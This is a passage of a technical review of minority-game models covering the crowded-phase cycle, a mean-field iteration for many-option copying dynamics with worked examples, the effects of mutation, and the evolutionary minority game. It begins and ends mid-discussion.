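Chow and Chau tested this deep in the crowded phase, with two to five options, M = 2 and two tables per agent. For each history, they found a pattern that repeated every k occurrences, where k is the number of options. The full cycle of k·k^M rounds, which is 27 rounds with three options and 125 with five, also appeared but was weaker than with two options. They saw a similar weakening in games with a smaller set of tables, which they attributed to the number of possible orders of the histories growing exponentially with k.

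Those smaller sets of tables can also destroy the cycle. As in the reduced set for the two-option game, Chow and Chau kept only tables of which any two disagree either about as often as they would by chance or on every history. In some of these sets, each table's answer to one history determines its answer to another. A result after either history then changes the scores for both, and the points no longer cancel in turn. The volatility still behaved much as in the basic game, so a reduced set that reproduces the volatility may give the wrong timing.

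The full cycle also depends on what the agents are told. In games with five options and M = 3, Chau and colleagues announced the second least crowded option instead of the winning one after each round. The full cycle almost vanished, while the pattern for each history became slightly stronger.

### When the cycle breaks

The alternation depends on agents still favouring the table that won a point at the last occurrence of the same history. Manuca and colleagues estimate how long this can last. Between two occurrences of a history, each other history comes up about once. An agent's two tables agree half the time, and the rest of the time one gains on the other. The gap between their scores therefore follows a random walk of about 2^M steps, and the chance that it ends at its starting value falls as 1/√(2^M).

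About N/√(2^M) agents are then still ready to react to the old result. They can decide the winning side only if they outweigh the random imbalance among the others, which is about √N. This requires N/√(2^M) > √N, which means 2^M < N, or α < 1. This estimate has the right order of magnitude, but the actual border is at about a third of that value.

The alternation weakens gradually as memory grows. With 101 agents and two tables each, the winner at an even occurrence of a history was almost always the opposite of the winner at the previous occurrence when memory was short. This happened about 70% of the time at M = 5, and still more than half the time at the border between the phases. For very long memories it happened only about a third of the time, because the fixed votes of agents whose two tables agree then usually produce the same winner again.

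Unequal starting scores can delay the cycle. If the tables that name one side after a given history start far ahead, that side stays crowded the next several times the history occurs, until the lead is gone. Jefferies and colleagues started a game with M = 2 from random scores between −100 and 100, and it took 174 rounds to settle into the eight-round cycle.

Noise in the agents' choices weakens the crowd because an agent sometimes uses its lower-scoring table when the difference in scores is small. Yeung and Zhang report that such noise lowers volatility in the crowded phase.

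The winning side can also keep alternating after the large swings have gone. *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space*, which describes games where the agents' tables change over time, gives an example with 101 agents, about 34 of whom can still switch sides. Of the other 67, about 50 choose the side that lost last time and about 17 choose the side that won. Even when all 34 switchers join the side that won, it has 51 agents against 50, so it loses by the smallest possible margin.

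## The mean-field iteration for many options

Response tables become impractical when agents have many options. With k options and a memory of M rounds, there are k^M histories, and *Multiple Choice Minority Game* gives the number of possible tables as k raised to the power k^M. For five options and a memory of two rounds, there are about 3 × 10^17 tables. Huang and colleagues dropped the tables and had agents copy one another instead, which makes the model simple enough to solve by hand.

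### Copying in place of tables

N agents choose among k options, and an option wins if at most N/k agents, its fair share, choose it. The agents are nodes in a network, and each sees which options its neighbours chose in the last round and which neighbours won.

All agents then choose again at the same moment:

- With probability p, the minority preference, an agent copies a winner. It lists the options of all its neighbours who won and draws one entry at random. If three winning neighbours hold an option, it is three times as likely to come up as an option that only one of them holds. If no neighbour won, the agent picks any of the k options at random.
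- With probability (1 − p)m, the agent mutates: it redraws its option at random without looking at anyone. The mutation probability m applies only to agents who are not copying.
- With probability (1 − p)(1 − m), the agent keeps its option.

Winners follow the same rule as losers, so a winner who copies may move to another winning option or stay where it is.

These rules replace the tables, scores and long histories of the basic game. *Dual Reinforcement Learning Synergy in Resource Allocation* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the learned strategies of the original game with the fixed rules of such network models, which use only local information. The agents here do not learn, so one that has copied and lost ten times in a row copies again with the same probability. They differ only in their current option and their place in the network, whereas agents in the basic game differ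 permanently because they drew different tables. Crowds form here because many agents copy the same winners.

Two simpler, two-option models resemble this one. In *A New Stochastic Strategy for the Minority Game*, winners stay and losers switch with probability p. The many-option model reduces to this rule when k = 2, m = 0 and every loser has a winning neighbour to copy. In *Self-organized Boolean game on networks*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues studied the two-option network game that Huang and colleagues cite for the mutation probability. Their agents do not know who won. With probability p, an agent looks at its neighbours and tends to choose the side that fewer of them took. Otherwise it keeps its side, except for a small probability m of switching.

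### Who arrives and who leaves

The mean-field iteration treats each agent's neighbours as a representative sample and therefore implies that every copier can find a winner. It also assumes that all winning options are equally popular, so copiers spread evenly over them.

Take a crowded option with n agents. Copiers never choose it, because nobody on it won. The changes are therefore:

- np agents leave because they copy a winner on another option.
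- n(1 − p)m agents redraw, and a fraction (k − 1)/k of them leave because they draw a different option.
- Of the N − n agents elsewhere, (N − n)(1 − p)m redraw, and a fraction 1/k of them arrive.

The expected popularity in the next round, n′, is

n′ = n − np − n(1 − p)m(k − 1)/k + (N − n)(1 − p)m/k

Most of this cancels. What remains is

n′ = cn + b, with c = (1 − p)(1 − m) and b = N(1 − p)m/k

Here cn is the number of agents who kept the option, so c is the carry-over factor. The term b is the option's share of the random redraws. In total, N(1 − p)m agents redraw, and they spread evenly over the k options regardless of their previous option.

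Now take a winning option in a group of k1 winning options. The random redraws work as before, but copiers now arrive as well. A copier already on the option draws it again with probability 1/k1, so np(k1 − 1)/k1 agents leave for the other winning options. From the rest of the population, (N − n)p/k1 copiers arrive. The sum is

n′ = cn + b + g, with g = Np/k1

The population contains Np copiers in total, and each of the k1 winning options receives an equal share g of them. This is the only difference between the two rules. (Huang and colleagues write α, β and γ for c, b and g.)

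The rules conserve the number of agents. Across all k options, cN agents stay, kb redraw and k1·g copy. These add up to N because every agent does exactly one of the three.

### The two-round cycle

Suppose the k options form two groups of k1 and k2 that win in alternate rounds. An option in the group of k1 then follows the two rules in turn:

low = c · high + b

high = c · low + b + g

Substituting one equation into the other gives

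high = (cb + b + g)/(1 − c²)

low = (cb + cg + b)/(1 − c²)

The same formulas apply to the other group with g = Np/k2, except that its options are low when the first group's are high.

The formulas are easier to interpret in a slightly different form:

high = b/(1 − c) + g/(1 − c²)

low = b/(1 − c) + cg/(1 − c²)

The term b/(1 − c) is the same in both rounds, so the difference between high and low comes entirely from the other term. The first term counts the agents who reached the option by a random redraw, in this round or an earlier one, and have kept it since. The other counts those who arrived as copiers and have kept it since. In the high round, g copiers have just arrived, and they join the c²g who remain from two rounds earlier, the c⁴g from four rounds earlier, and so on. In the low round, no copiers arrive, and only a fraction c of the previous round's copiers remain.

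The case with two options and no mutation provides a quick check of the formulas. With k1 = 1 and m = 0, they reduce to N/(2 − p) for the high value and N(1 − p)/(2 − p) for the low one. If losers switch half the time (p = 1/2), the two sides take turns holding two thirds of the population. This is consistent because half of the two thirds on the losing side switch each round, which leaves one third there and brings the other side up to two thirds.

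Small errors in the starting value die out. Both rules multiply the old popularity by c and add a fixed number, so an option that starts with e too many agents has ce too many after one round and c²e after a full cycle. The factor c is below 1 unless nobody copies or mutates. With p = m = 0.5, c is 0.25 and each cycle removes fifteen sixteenths of the error. With m = 1, every agent either copies or redraws, so c is zero and the error disappears after one round.

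An error large enough to take a crowded option below the fair share makes that option win when it should have lost, so the next step follows the wrong rule. For the same reason, the formulas describe a real cycle only if the high value is above N/k and the low value is not, which limits the groupings that can last.

### An example with 1,000 agents

Let 1,000 agents choose among five options that form groups of two and three, with p = m = 0.5. The fair share is 200. The carry-over factor is 0.25, and each option receives b = 50 agents from random redraws. When the two options of the smaller group have won, each receives 250 copiers. When the three options of the larger group have won, each receives 166.7. The formulas then give:

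| | Each of the 2 options | Each of the 3 options | All five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd rounds | 333.3 | 111.1 | 1,000 |
| Even rounds | 133.3 | 244.4 | 1,000 |

All four values are on the correct side of 200, so the two groups do take turns winning. The values are expected values, so they don't have to be whole numbers.

The amplitude is 100 for the options in the smaller group and 66.7 for those in the larger one. This is because a net 400 agents move between the groups each round, and they are spread over two options in the smaller group but three in the larger. The mean is 233.3 for options in the smaller group, which is above the fair share, and 177.8 for those in the larger one, which is below it.

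The next table shows how the population gets from an odd round to an even one. In the odd round, the two options of the smaller group are crowded. Of the 1,000 agents, 500 copy, 250 redraw and 250 stay.

| Agents in the next round | On each of the 2 crowded options | On each of the 3 winning options |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their option | 83.3 | 27.8 |
| Redrew at random | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Copied a winner | 0 | 166.7 |
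| Total | 133.3 | 244.4 |

The iteration approaches the cycle even when it starts elsewhere. Suppose the two crowded options begin with 300 agents each instead of 333.3, and the other three share the remaining 400. The popularity of each of the two options over successive steps is then 300, 125, 331.3, 132.8, 333.2. The initial shortfall of 33.3 agents falls to 2.1 after one cycle and to 0.1 after two.

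### Why the copiers overshoot

In the odd round, each of the three winning options has 111.1 agents, and together they have room for about 267 more. Half of the 667 agents on crowded options copy, so 333 leave at once for those 267 places. The overshoot is larger in the even round, when 367 copiers move to two winning options that have room for only 133 more agents. Agents on crowded options are right to think that there is space elsewhere, but the copiers do not know how many others are about to make the same move.

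Random redraws account for the rest of the 400 agents who change groups on balance. On their own they could not sustain an oscillation. Without copying (p = 0), the rule becomes

n′ − N/k = (1 − m)(n − N/k)

so a crowded option loses some of its excess in every round but never drops below the fair share. The simulations by Zhou and colleagues show the same contrast in their two-option game. They started 1,001 agents with 701 on one side. When agents ignored their neighbours and switched with probability 0.01, the excess drained away over about 170 rounds without any oscillation. When all agents reacted to their neighbours, the majority jumped from side to side for about 30 rounds.

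The oscillation in Zhou's game fades, while the one in Huang and colleagues' many-option model continues at full size, probably because agents react differently to a small excess. In Zhou's game, an agent who looks at its neighbours chooses a side with a probability equal to the share of neighbours on the opposite side, so a slight majority causes only a slight reaction. In the many-option model, an option with just one agent too many loses, and the same fraction of its agents leave as if it had hundreds too many.

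If 501 of 1,000 agents are on one side, with two options, p = 0.9 and m = 0, Zhou's rule gives an expected 499.2 agents on that side in the next round. The copying rule gives about 50, because nine tenths of the 501 copy the winners on the other side.

In a steady two-round cycle, agents who copy a winner always lose, because every option that has just won is crowded in the next round. This happens only because so many agents copy at once. In the example with five options, all 500 agents who copy in a given round lose. Agents who redraw at random win 40% of the time in one kind of round and 60% in the other, averaging 50%. Agents who keep their option do best, winning about 70% of the time, because most of them are on options that the copiers have just left.

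### Comparison with simulations

Huang and colleagues tested the formulas on a fully connected network, where every agent is a neighbour of every other. They used 10,000 agents, 16 options, p = 0.45 and m = 1, and looked at two ways of dividing the options. The fair share is 625, and the formulas predict:

| Grouping state | Group | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) | Either group | 906 | 344 |
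| (7, 9) | Group of 7 | 987 | 344 |
| (7, 9) | Group of 9 | 844 | 344 |

The simulated popularities agreed very well with the predicted ones. In *Triple grouping and period-three oscillations in minority-game dynamics*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2014) repeated the comparison with three options and 250,000 agents over a range of p, and the fully connected simulations again matched the iteration.

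The agreement is close partly because these populations are large. Dong and colleagues use a binomial distribution to describe how an option's popularity varies randomly around its expected value. For an expected popularity of 906 out of 10,000, the standard deviation is about 29 agents, much smaller than the swing of 562. With only 100 agents, the expected popularity would swing between about 3 and 9, with a standard deviation of almost 3 at the higher value. The pattern would then be much harder to see.

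Neither comparison tests the part of the formulas that describes carry-over between rounds. Huang and colleagues set m = 1, and Dong and colleagues have no separate mutation probability, which amounts to the same thing. Nobody then keeps an old option by default, so c is zero. The simulations do confirm the contributions of the copiers and the random redraws. The carry-over term is a simple head count and is unlikely to be wrong, though a run with m = 0.5 would have been a stronger test.

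Huang and colleagues also write that a mutating agent picks a *different* option, but their equations let it redraw the one it already has. The wording may come from the game of Zhou and colleagues, where an agent with two options can only switch to the other. Forcing a different option is the same as redrawing from all k options with m multiplied by k/(k − 1). In the example with 1,000 agents, the smaller group would then alternate between about 336 and 126 instead of 333 and 133.

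The test with 16 options could hardly have shown which rule the simulations used. In the (8, 8) state, the rule in the text gives about 917 and 333, while the equations give 906 and 344, a difference of 11 agents that is well within the scatter of a single round. Dong and colleagues later restated the model with agents drawing from all k options, which supports the version in the equations.

On a square lattice, where each agent has four neighbours, Huang and colleagues found that the results deviated noticeably from the formulas. Some copiers have no winning neighbour to copy. In the (8, 8) state, the formulas predict that 72.5% of all agents are on crowded options. If agents mix evenly, the chance that all four neighbours have lost is 0.725⁴, or about 28%. Such a copier picks an option at random and may well end up on a crowded one, so fewer agents change groups.

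Huang and colleagues added this effect for losing agents, and the corrected formulas agreed well with their lattice simulations. Dong and colleagues also applied it to winners who copy. Their version reduces the amplitude in the (8, 8) state from 281 to 222, with options alternating between about 847 and 403.

### What the iteration assumes

The overshoot depends on all agents choosing at once, before they can see each other's choices. In *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics*, Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2023) studied a population in which one randomly chosen agent moves at a time, knowing the current popularity of two options. Some agents prefer the rarer option and others the more common one. A finite population of this kind can fluctuate forever, but they proved that the fluctuations almost surely vanish as the population grows. In one example, they increased the population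 from 30 to 3,840 agents, and the gap between the highest and lowest shares of agents choosing an option shrank until it disappeared.

Their agents differ from copiers, but the same reasoning probably applies here. If agents in the many-option game moved one at a time and saw up-to-date results, an option would stop attracting copiers as soon as it passed the fair share.

Oscillations may not require agents to move at exactly the same time. Mosetti, Challet and Solomon (2009), in *Structure-preserving desynchronization of minority games*, staggered the agents' moves in the basic game. The phases and the pattern of fluctuations survived even when the moves were as far out of step as possible, provided that the timing was deterministic, but disappeared when the timing became too random. This suggests that oscillations depend on many agents reacting to the same information before it is out of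 date, which can still happen when agents move at different times on a regular schedule.

*A refined mean field approximation of synchronous discrete-time population models* (Gast, Latella and Massink, 2018) restates a theorem that justifies this kind of iteration. If all agents move at once, and independently of each other given the current shares, the shares in any fixed round converge to the deterministic values as the number of agents, N, grows. The paper also shows that the error in the expected shares shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

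However, the theorem requires the agents' probabilities to change smoothly with the shares. In the minority game they jump at the fair share, where one extra agent turns a winning option into a losing one. The iteration should still be reliable as long as popularity stays well away from the fair share. In the example with 1,000 agents, the closest it gets is 244 agents, which is 44 above the fair share. By a rough calculation, the random scatter there is about 20 agents, so an option would occasionally land on the wrong side of the fair share and disturb the cycle. With 100,000 agents, the margin is about 4,400 and the scatter only about 200.

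**Equal popularity within a group.** The term Np/k1 gives every winning option the same number of copiers. Under the actual rule, more popular winning options attract more copiers, because more of the copiers' winning neighbours hold them. Dong and colleagues therefore write the copiers' contribution as pN·n/N_win, where N_win is the total number of agents on winning options.

This makes differences within a group more persistent than the factor c² suggests. Suppose the two options of the smaller group have 143.3 and 123.3 agents in their winning round instead of 133.3 each. The more popular one attracts more copiers, and the gap grows from 20 to 42.5. Both options are now crowded and lose three quarters of their agents, which reduces the gap to 10.6, and the redrawing agents then arrive in equal shares. A full cycle removes only about half of the gap, whereas it removes fifteen sixteenths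 of an error in the group's total. The random redraws even out the options, and without them the ratio between two options in the same group would never change.

Agents also need someone to copy. If p = 1, every agent leaves the crowded options, and the formula gives a low value of zero. The empty options count as winners in the next round, but there is no one on them to copy, so every agent has to choose at random and the formula no longer applies.

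Agents remember only the last result, so they never notice that the groups take turns. An agent who remembered a few more rounds could choose an option that had just been crowded and win every time. Dong and colleagues expect players with information about the whole game to exploit a regular oscillation in this way and so destroy it. They argue that the model is more relevant where most people see only a small part of the system and cannot recognise the pattern in time.

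## How mutation changes the amplitude and the mean

Raising the mutation probability m in the many-option game increases b, the number of random redraws that each option receives, and lowers the carry-over factor c, the share of agents who keep their option. The number of copiers stays at Np. More random redrawing makes the swings wider, even though it spreads agents evenly over the options.

### Formulas for amplitude, mean and offset

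In the two-round cycle, the popularity of an option in a group of k1 obeys

high = c · low + b + g

low = c · high + b

where g is the number of copiers who arrive at each winning option. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes b:

high − low = g − c(high − low)

The difference is therefore g/(1 + c), and the amplitude is half of that:

amplitude = g/(2(1 + c))

Adding the two equations gives the mean:

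mean = (2b + g)/(2(1 − c))

The offset is the distance of this mean from the fair share N/k. With b and g written out, it becomes

offset = Np|k/k1 − 2|/(2k(1 − c))

These results match those of Huang and colleagues. For the other group, k2 replaces k1. The offset is zero if the two groups have the same number of options. Otherwise the mean lies above the fair share in the smaller group and below it in the larger one.

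The table applies the formulas to the earlier example of 1,000 agents and five options, with p = 0.5 and a fair share of 200. The values are for each of the two options in the smaller group.

| m | c | High | Low | Amplitude | Mean | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 333.3 | 166.7 | 83.3 | 250 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 333.3 | 133.3 | 100 | 233.3 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 350 | 100 | 125 | 225 | 25 |

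Going from no mutation to full mutation increases the amplitude by 50% and halves the offset. The low value drops by 67 agents, while the high value rises by only 17. In the larger group, the amplitude also increases by 50%, from 55.6 to 83.3, and the mean rises from 166.7 to 183.3.

The variance around the fair share, which is the amplitude squared plus the offset squared, rises from about 9,400 to 16,250 because the wider swing adds more than the smaller offset removes. The average number of winners per round falls from 333 to 250.

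In general, full mutation multiplies the amplitude by 2 − p and the offset by p. At p = 0.9 the amplitude grows by only 10%, because the 90% of agents who are copying cannot mutate.

Huang and colleagues ran all their simulations at m = 1, so their results do not test this trend. The formula has separate support at m = 0, where there is no mutation. With two options, it gives a difference of Np/(2 − p) between the two sides, and *Evolutionary Minority Games*, by Metzler and Horn, gives the same value for the game in which winners stay and losers switch with probability p. For m between 0 and 1, the trend is inferred from the head count used to derive the formulas.

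### Why the swing gets wider

The reason is easier to see if popularity is measured from the fair share. For a crowded option, the rule becomes

new distance = c · old distance − pN/k

In the example, pN/k is 100 agents. Without mutation, a crowded option starts 133.3 agents above the fair share. Half of the agents stay put, so half of this excess remains, and copying then reduces the option by 100 agents, to 33.3 below the fair share. With full mutation, the option starts 150 agents above the fair share. None of the excess remains, so copying leaves the option 100 below.

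Agents who don't switch are mostly on the options that the copiers are about to leave. By staying, they keep those options from emptying as much in the next round, which reduces the amplitude of the oscillation. Mutation replaces these agents with others who spread evenly over all the options.

Mutation changes the mean for a different reason. Without mutation, agents change groups only by copying, and a fraction p of the crowded group leaves in every round. In a steady cycle the flows in the two directions must be equal, so both groups must be equally large when they are crowded. In the example, the crowded group has 667 agents, whether it consists of two options with 333.3 agents each or three with 222.2 each. Each group therefore holds half the population on average, however many options it has, so the two-option group averages 500 agents, or 250 per option. With mutation, agents that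 redraw their option spread evenly over options instead of groups, which pulls the mean towards 200.

Mutation has the opposite effect on the swings in some other games. Mobilia (2009, *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations*) studied three species, each of which beats one of the other two and loses to the other. The winner of an encounter gains 1 and the loser loses ε. Individuals also mutate into each of the other two species at a rate μ. In a very large, well-mixed population with ε above 1, steady cycles exist only if μ is below (ε − 1)/18. For ε = 1.225, this threshold is 0.0125. At μ = 0.001, a species' share of the population swings almost from 0 to 1. At 0.01 it oscillates less widely around 1/3, and at 0.02 the oscillation dies out.

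The difference probably comes from how quickly the swings reverse. A species that is common now was also common a moment ago, so the excess shrinks if part of the population forgets its past. In the two-round cycle, an option that is crowded now was uncrowded one round ago, so the remaining influence of the past counteracts the present swing, and removing it makes the swing larger.

The result also depends on which agents mutate. *Boolean Game on Scale-free Networks*, by Ma, Zhou and colleagues, extends the two-option game of Zhou and colleagues, in which agents who consult their neighbours tend to choose the opposite side. In the new version, any agent reverses its decision with probability m, even if it has just consulted a neighbour. At m = 0.5 every choice is a coin flip, whatever the value of p. When p was large, the variance fell as m rose from 0 to 0.5. Mutation here disrupts the reactions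 that cause the swings, whereas in the many-option game it does not affect the agents who copy.

### Mutation without copying

If nobody copies (p = 0), g is zero, and so are the amplitude and the offset. Popularity then only fluctuates randomly around N/k. For any m above zero, every agent eventually redraws its option at random, independently of the others, so the variance of popularity has the coin-flip value.

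The mutation probability determines only how long a chance excess lasts. At m = 0.01, half of the excess remains after about 69 rounds, while at m = 1 it is gone after one. The popularities in Huang and colleagues' simulation with p = 0 and m = 1 looked random. Zhou and colleagues also found the coin-flip variance at p = 0 in 10,000-round runs of their two-option game.

### The evolutionary minority game

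In another family of models, mutation changes how an agent tends to behave instead of changing its current option. *Self-Organized Segregation within an Evolving Population* (Johnson, Hui and colleagues, 1999) introduced this evolutionary minority game. Agents choose between two sides, and all of them see the same prediction, which is the side that won the last time the current history occurred. Each agent follows the prediction with a probability given by its gene, a number between 0 and 1, and otherwise chooses the other side.

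An agent gains a point when it wins and loses a point when it loses. If its score falls below a threshold d, such as −4, it mutates by drawing a new gene from an interval around the old one, and its score resets to zero.

In a simulation with 101 agents, Johnson and colleagues found that the genes gathered near 0 and 1. About half the agents nearly always followed the prediction, and the rest nearly always opposed it. The researchers had thought that the genes might spread evenly, or gather around 1/2 because neither side is better in advance. Attendance fluctuated less than it would if agents flipped coins. Random histories produced essentially the same distribution of genes, so the content of the prediction hardly matters.

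Cautious agents, whose genes are near 1/2, do worse because of their own effect on the result. Chen, Wang and Yuan illustrate this in *Theory of Phase Transition in the Evolutionary Minority Game* with three agents whose genes are 0, 1/2 and 1. The two extreme agents always choose opposite sides, so the cautious agent always puts its own side in the majority. It therefore loses every round, while each extreme agent loses only half the time.

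### Oscillations decide which genes survive

Hod and Nakar, in *Self-Segregation vs. Clustering in the Evolutionary Minority Game*, changed the reward for winning to R points and left the penalty for losing at one point. They simulated 10,001 agents with d = −4 and averaged over ten runs of 100,000 rounds. At R = 1 the genes gathered at the extremes, as before. At R = 0.992 the distribution had two peaks some distance from the ends, and at R = 0.971, a cut of about 3% in the reward, the genes clustered around 1/2 instead.

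The average gene also kept oscillating around 1/2, and the oscillation became larger and faster as R fell. In *Temporal oscillations and phase transitions in the evolutionary minority game*, Nakar and Hod attribute the oscillation to the delay that the scores create. Suppose the average gene is below 1/2. Most agents then oppose the prediction, so those with high genes win. Agents with low genes lose points, and when their scores run out they mutate, which raises the average.

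Once the average passes 1/2, agents with high genes start to lose, but they don't mutate yet because they have points saved up. Many agents with low genes are still close to the threshold, where one more loss makes them mutate. So the average keeps rising until the agents with high genes have used up their points, and then it starts to fall.

At R = 1, the chance of winning for an agent with a gene of 0 varied between about 0.2 and 0.8, with a period of about 40 rounds. At R = 0.8 it varied between almost 0 and 1, with a period of about 10 rounds. Agents with a gene of 1/2 won about half the time throughout.

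To show how this affects survival, Nakar and Hod compare an extreme agent that wins and loses in strict alternation with a cautious one that wins 49.5% of the time at random. At R = 1, the extreme agent's score always returns to its starting value, so it never has to mutate, while the cautious agent will eventually have a run of losses bad enough to force a mutation. When R is below 1, the extreme agent loses a little in every cycle and is certain to reach the mutation threshold. The cautious agent then has the advantage because it may have a lucky run. If there is no reward for winning and a single loss forces a mutation, the extreme agent lasts 1.5 rounds on average and the cautious one 1.98.

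Hod, in *Time-Dependent Random Walks and the Theory of Complex Adaptive Systems*, derived the same pattern by treating the score as a random walk that ends at the threshold. A walker survives best when its chance of a gain oscillates strongly if gains and losses balance, but when that chance is constant if losses outweigh gains. At R = 0.8, an agent has to win about 56% of its rounds to keep its score from falling. An agent that alternates between winning and losing wins only half, so its score falls over time.

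### A dispute about the updating rule

In *Comment on "Self-Segregation versus Clustering in the Evolutionary Minority Game"*, Burgos, Ceva and Perazzo attributed the clustering and the oscillations to the way agents mutated. In Hod and Nakar's simulations, a mutating agent drew its new gene from the whole range between 0 and 1. Burgos and colleagues let the gene move by at most 0.1 and reflected it back into the range if it crossed either end. With R below 1, they found no clustering comparable to Hod and Nakar's and no oscillation of the average gene, only small random fluctuations.

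Hod and Nakar replied in *Strategy updating rules and strategy distributions in dynamical multiagent systems*, where they simulated 10,001 agents at R = 0.8 with three updating rules. In one, agents drew the new gene from the whole range. The other two used steps of 0.1. One of these reflected genes that crossed an end of the range, and the other made them reappear at the opposite end. The chance of winning for an agent with a gene of 0 oscillated in all three cases. Reflection gave smaller and slower oscillations and an almost flat distribution of genes. When genes could reappear at the opposite end, the oscillations were closer to those with random redraws, and agents again gathered at intermediate genes.

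The two groups may have disagreed about the oscillations partly because Burgos and colleagues looked at the average gene, while Hod and Nakar's reply shows the chance of winning. The chance of winning is sensitive to very small imbalances. With 10,001 agents and an average gene of 0.51, about 100 more than half of the agents follow the prediction in a typical round. The random scatter is at most 50, so an agent that always opposes the prediction wins at least 97% of the time. An oscillation of 0.01 in the average gene would therefore be easy to overlook, even though it would largely determine the chance of winning.

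Burgos and colleagues were right on the main point, that the updating rule matters a great deal. In Hod and Nakar's own simulations at R = 0.7, the average number of winners falls steadily as the mutation step grows, because larger steps cause larger swings in attendance.

Chen and colleagues explain both sets of results by comparing two costs. Cautious agents lose because of their own effect on the outcome, a cost that shrinks as the population grows. Extreme agents lose whenever the two opposing camps are unequal, and this imbalance grows with the number of agents who switch camps in each round. The costs are about equal when this number is around √N. For a game in which agents redraw their genes at random, the critical population size is

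N_c = [|d|/(A(1 − R))]²

where A is a constant of order one. For R below 1, larger populations cluster around 1/2 and smaller ones split to the extremes. Agents mutate on average every 2|d|/(1 − R) rounds, which with d = −4 is about 276 rounds at R = 0.971 but only 40 at R = 0.8. A small mutation step moves fewer agents from one camp to the other and so favours the extremes. Letting genes reappear at the opposite end favours clustering, because an agent can then jump from near 0 to near 1 in a single mutation.

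The formula fits simulations of the original game well but needs a correction if only the genes 0, 1/2 and 1 are allowed. Chen, Wang and Yuan, in *Theory of the Three-Group Evolutionary Minority Game*, found that in this case extreme agents switch in bursts, with quiet rounds in between. The relevant number is how many agents switch in a burst, which is larger than the average over all rounds.

### Patience and response time

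In these games an agent's score includes every round since its last mutation, so old wins can hide recent losses. Hod and Nakar, in *Evolutionary Minority Game*, replaced it with a moving average that gives most weight to roughly the last T rounds. An agent mutates when this average falls below a threshold D, and then waits T rounds before it considers mutating again. T is the response time, and a low D describes a patient agent, one that tolerates some losses. (The paper's abstract speaks of patient agents with a "high mutation threshold", but the definition in the text is the reverse.)

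With 10,001 agents and T = 25, the genes clustered around 1/2 when the threshold was high and at the two extremes when it was intermediate. Very patient populations formed three peaks, at both ends and in the middle, but this pattern occasionally collapsed into a single central cluster for a short time. The average number of winners was highest when D was slightly below zero. For some thresholds, the average fell well below the coin-flip level, so the agents would have done better without adapting.

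Hod and Nakar then let each agent have its own threshold and response time. Patient agents won most often. Agents with very short response times also won more than half their rounds, while those with intermediate response times did worst. The benefit of reacting quickly depends on the others being slower. When no agent had a response time above 8 rounds, the slowest agents did best.

### Small mutations and imitation

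Metzler and Horn argue that the original evolutionary game is a poor model of selection. In that game, an unsuccessful agent gets a modified version of its own gene or a random new one, so a rare gene can spread even if it performs worse than average. In their version, the unsuccessful agent copies the gene of another randomly chosen agent, with a small random change, so genes that survive longer than average become more common.

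With 501 agents, the volatility was about 0.021 per agent, compared with 0.31 in the original evolutionary game and 1 for coin flips. The difference in size between the two sides had a standard deviation of about 3 agents, compared with 12 and 22 in the other two cases. Lowering the reward for winning no longer eliminated the split to the extremes. With three options, nearly every agent came to specialise in one of them.

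The small mutations were essential because without them a gene that disappears can never return, and the population ends up with the few genes that happened to survive the early rounds. Smaller mutations gave better coordination, but the population took longer to reach it. Challet and Zhang had seen something similar in the basic game when they repeatedly replaced the worst agent with a copy of the best. Fluctuations fell if one of the copy's response tables was new, but if the copies were exact, the population eventually consisted of clones and attendance swung wildly.

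### Why the effects differ

In the many-option game, agents mutate whether they have won or lost, so mutation is not a response to the crowd. Its main effect is to remove the agents who would have stayed put. Copying causes the oscillation, which continues without mutation. In the example with 1,000 agents, the amplitude without mutation is two thirds of the amplitude with full mutation.

In the evolutionary game, agents mutate when they lose, so mutation plays the role that copying plays in the many-option game. If genes could not change, the balance between agents who follow the prediction and those who oppose it would not change either. Larger or more frequent mutations widen the swings because more agents switch camps before the scores reflect the new balance. Small mutations can bring attendance below the coin-flip level because successful agents keep their genes, which lets the two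 camps settle.

Imitation also works differently in the two families. In the many-option game, many agents copy last round's winners at the same time. In Metzler and Horn's model, an agent copies another only after its own score has run out, and it copies a lasting tendency.

In one version of the game, losers switch sides with some probability, and each agent has its own switching probability that evolves. When failed agents drew a new probability at random, the average settled at about 0.1, and the winning side still changed in nearly every round. When they copied another agent's probability with a small enough mutation, the probabilities shrank to around 1/N. Only a few agents then switched in each round, and the volatility for the whole population fell to the order of 1, close to the best possible value.

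## How options split into two groups

The two-round cycle depends on the options already being divided into two groups that win in alternate rounds. A nearly even start can produce this division. For example, if 1,000 agents choose among five options with p = m = 0.5, chance might put 204, 203, 199, 198 and 196 agents on them. The first two options are just above the fair share of 200, so they lose and every copier goes to the other three. The expected popularities in the next round are 101, 101, 268, 266 and 264. The other three are now above the fair share and lose, so one round later the expected popularities are about 326, 325, 117, 117 and 116.

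Within two rounds, differences of a few agents grow into swings of more than a hundred. One group consists of the options that happened to start above the fair share, and the other of those that started below it. A different start could have put one option in the first group and four in the second, but not every such division lasts.

### Why the smaller group swings more

Some properties of the groups follow from the fixed number of agents alone. If each option in the group of k1 has n1 agents and each option in the group of k2 has n2, then in every round

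k1·n1 + k2·n2 = N

The fair shares also add up to N, so subtracting them gives

k1(n1 − N/k) = −k2(n2 − N/k)

One group's excess over its fair share equals the other group's shortfall, and the smaller group spreads this difference over fewer options. Each option in the first group is therefore k2/k1 times as far from the fair share as each option in the second. Since this holds in every round, the amplitudes and offsets have the same ratio, and the variances around the fair share have the ratio (k2/k1)².

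With groups of two and three, options in the smaller group have 1.5 times the amplitude and 2.25 times the variance of those in the larger group. With groups of four and twelve, the factors are 3 and 9.

Huang and colleagues found that the variances in their simulations with five options agreed very well with this ratio. This is good evidence that the options in a group have nearly equal popularity, but weak evidence for the rest of the theory, because the derivation does not involve copying or mutation. Any rule that kept the options in two groups, with equal popularity within each group, would give the same ratio.

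### Which group sizes are possible

For the groups to take turns winning, every option must cross the fair share in every round. An option swings around its own mean, so it crosses only if its amplitude is larger than its offset. If k1 is the smaller group, the earlier formulas for the two quantities give

offset/amplitude = (1 − 2k1/k)(1 + c)/(1 − c)

where c = (1 − p)(1 − m) is again the carry-over factor. The ratio is the same for both groups. Requiring it to be below 1 leads to

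k1 > kc/(1 + c)

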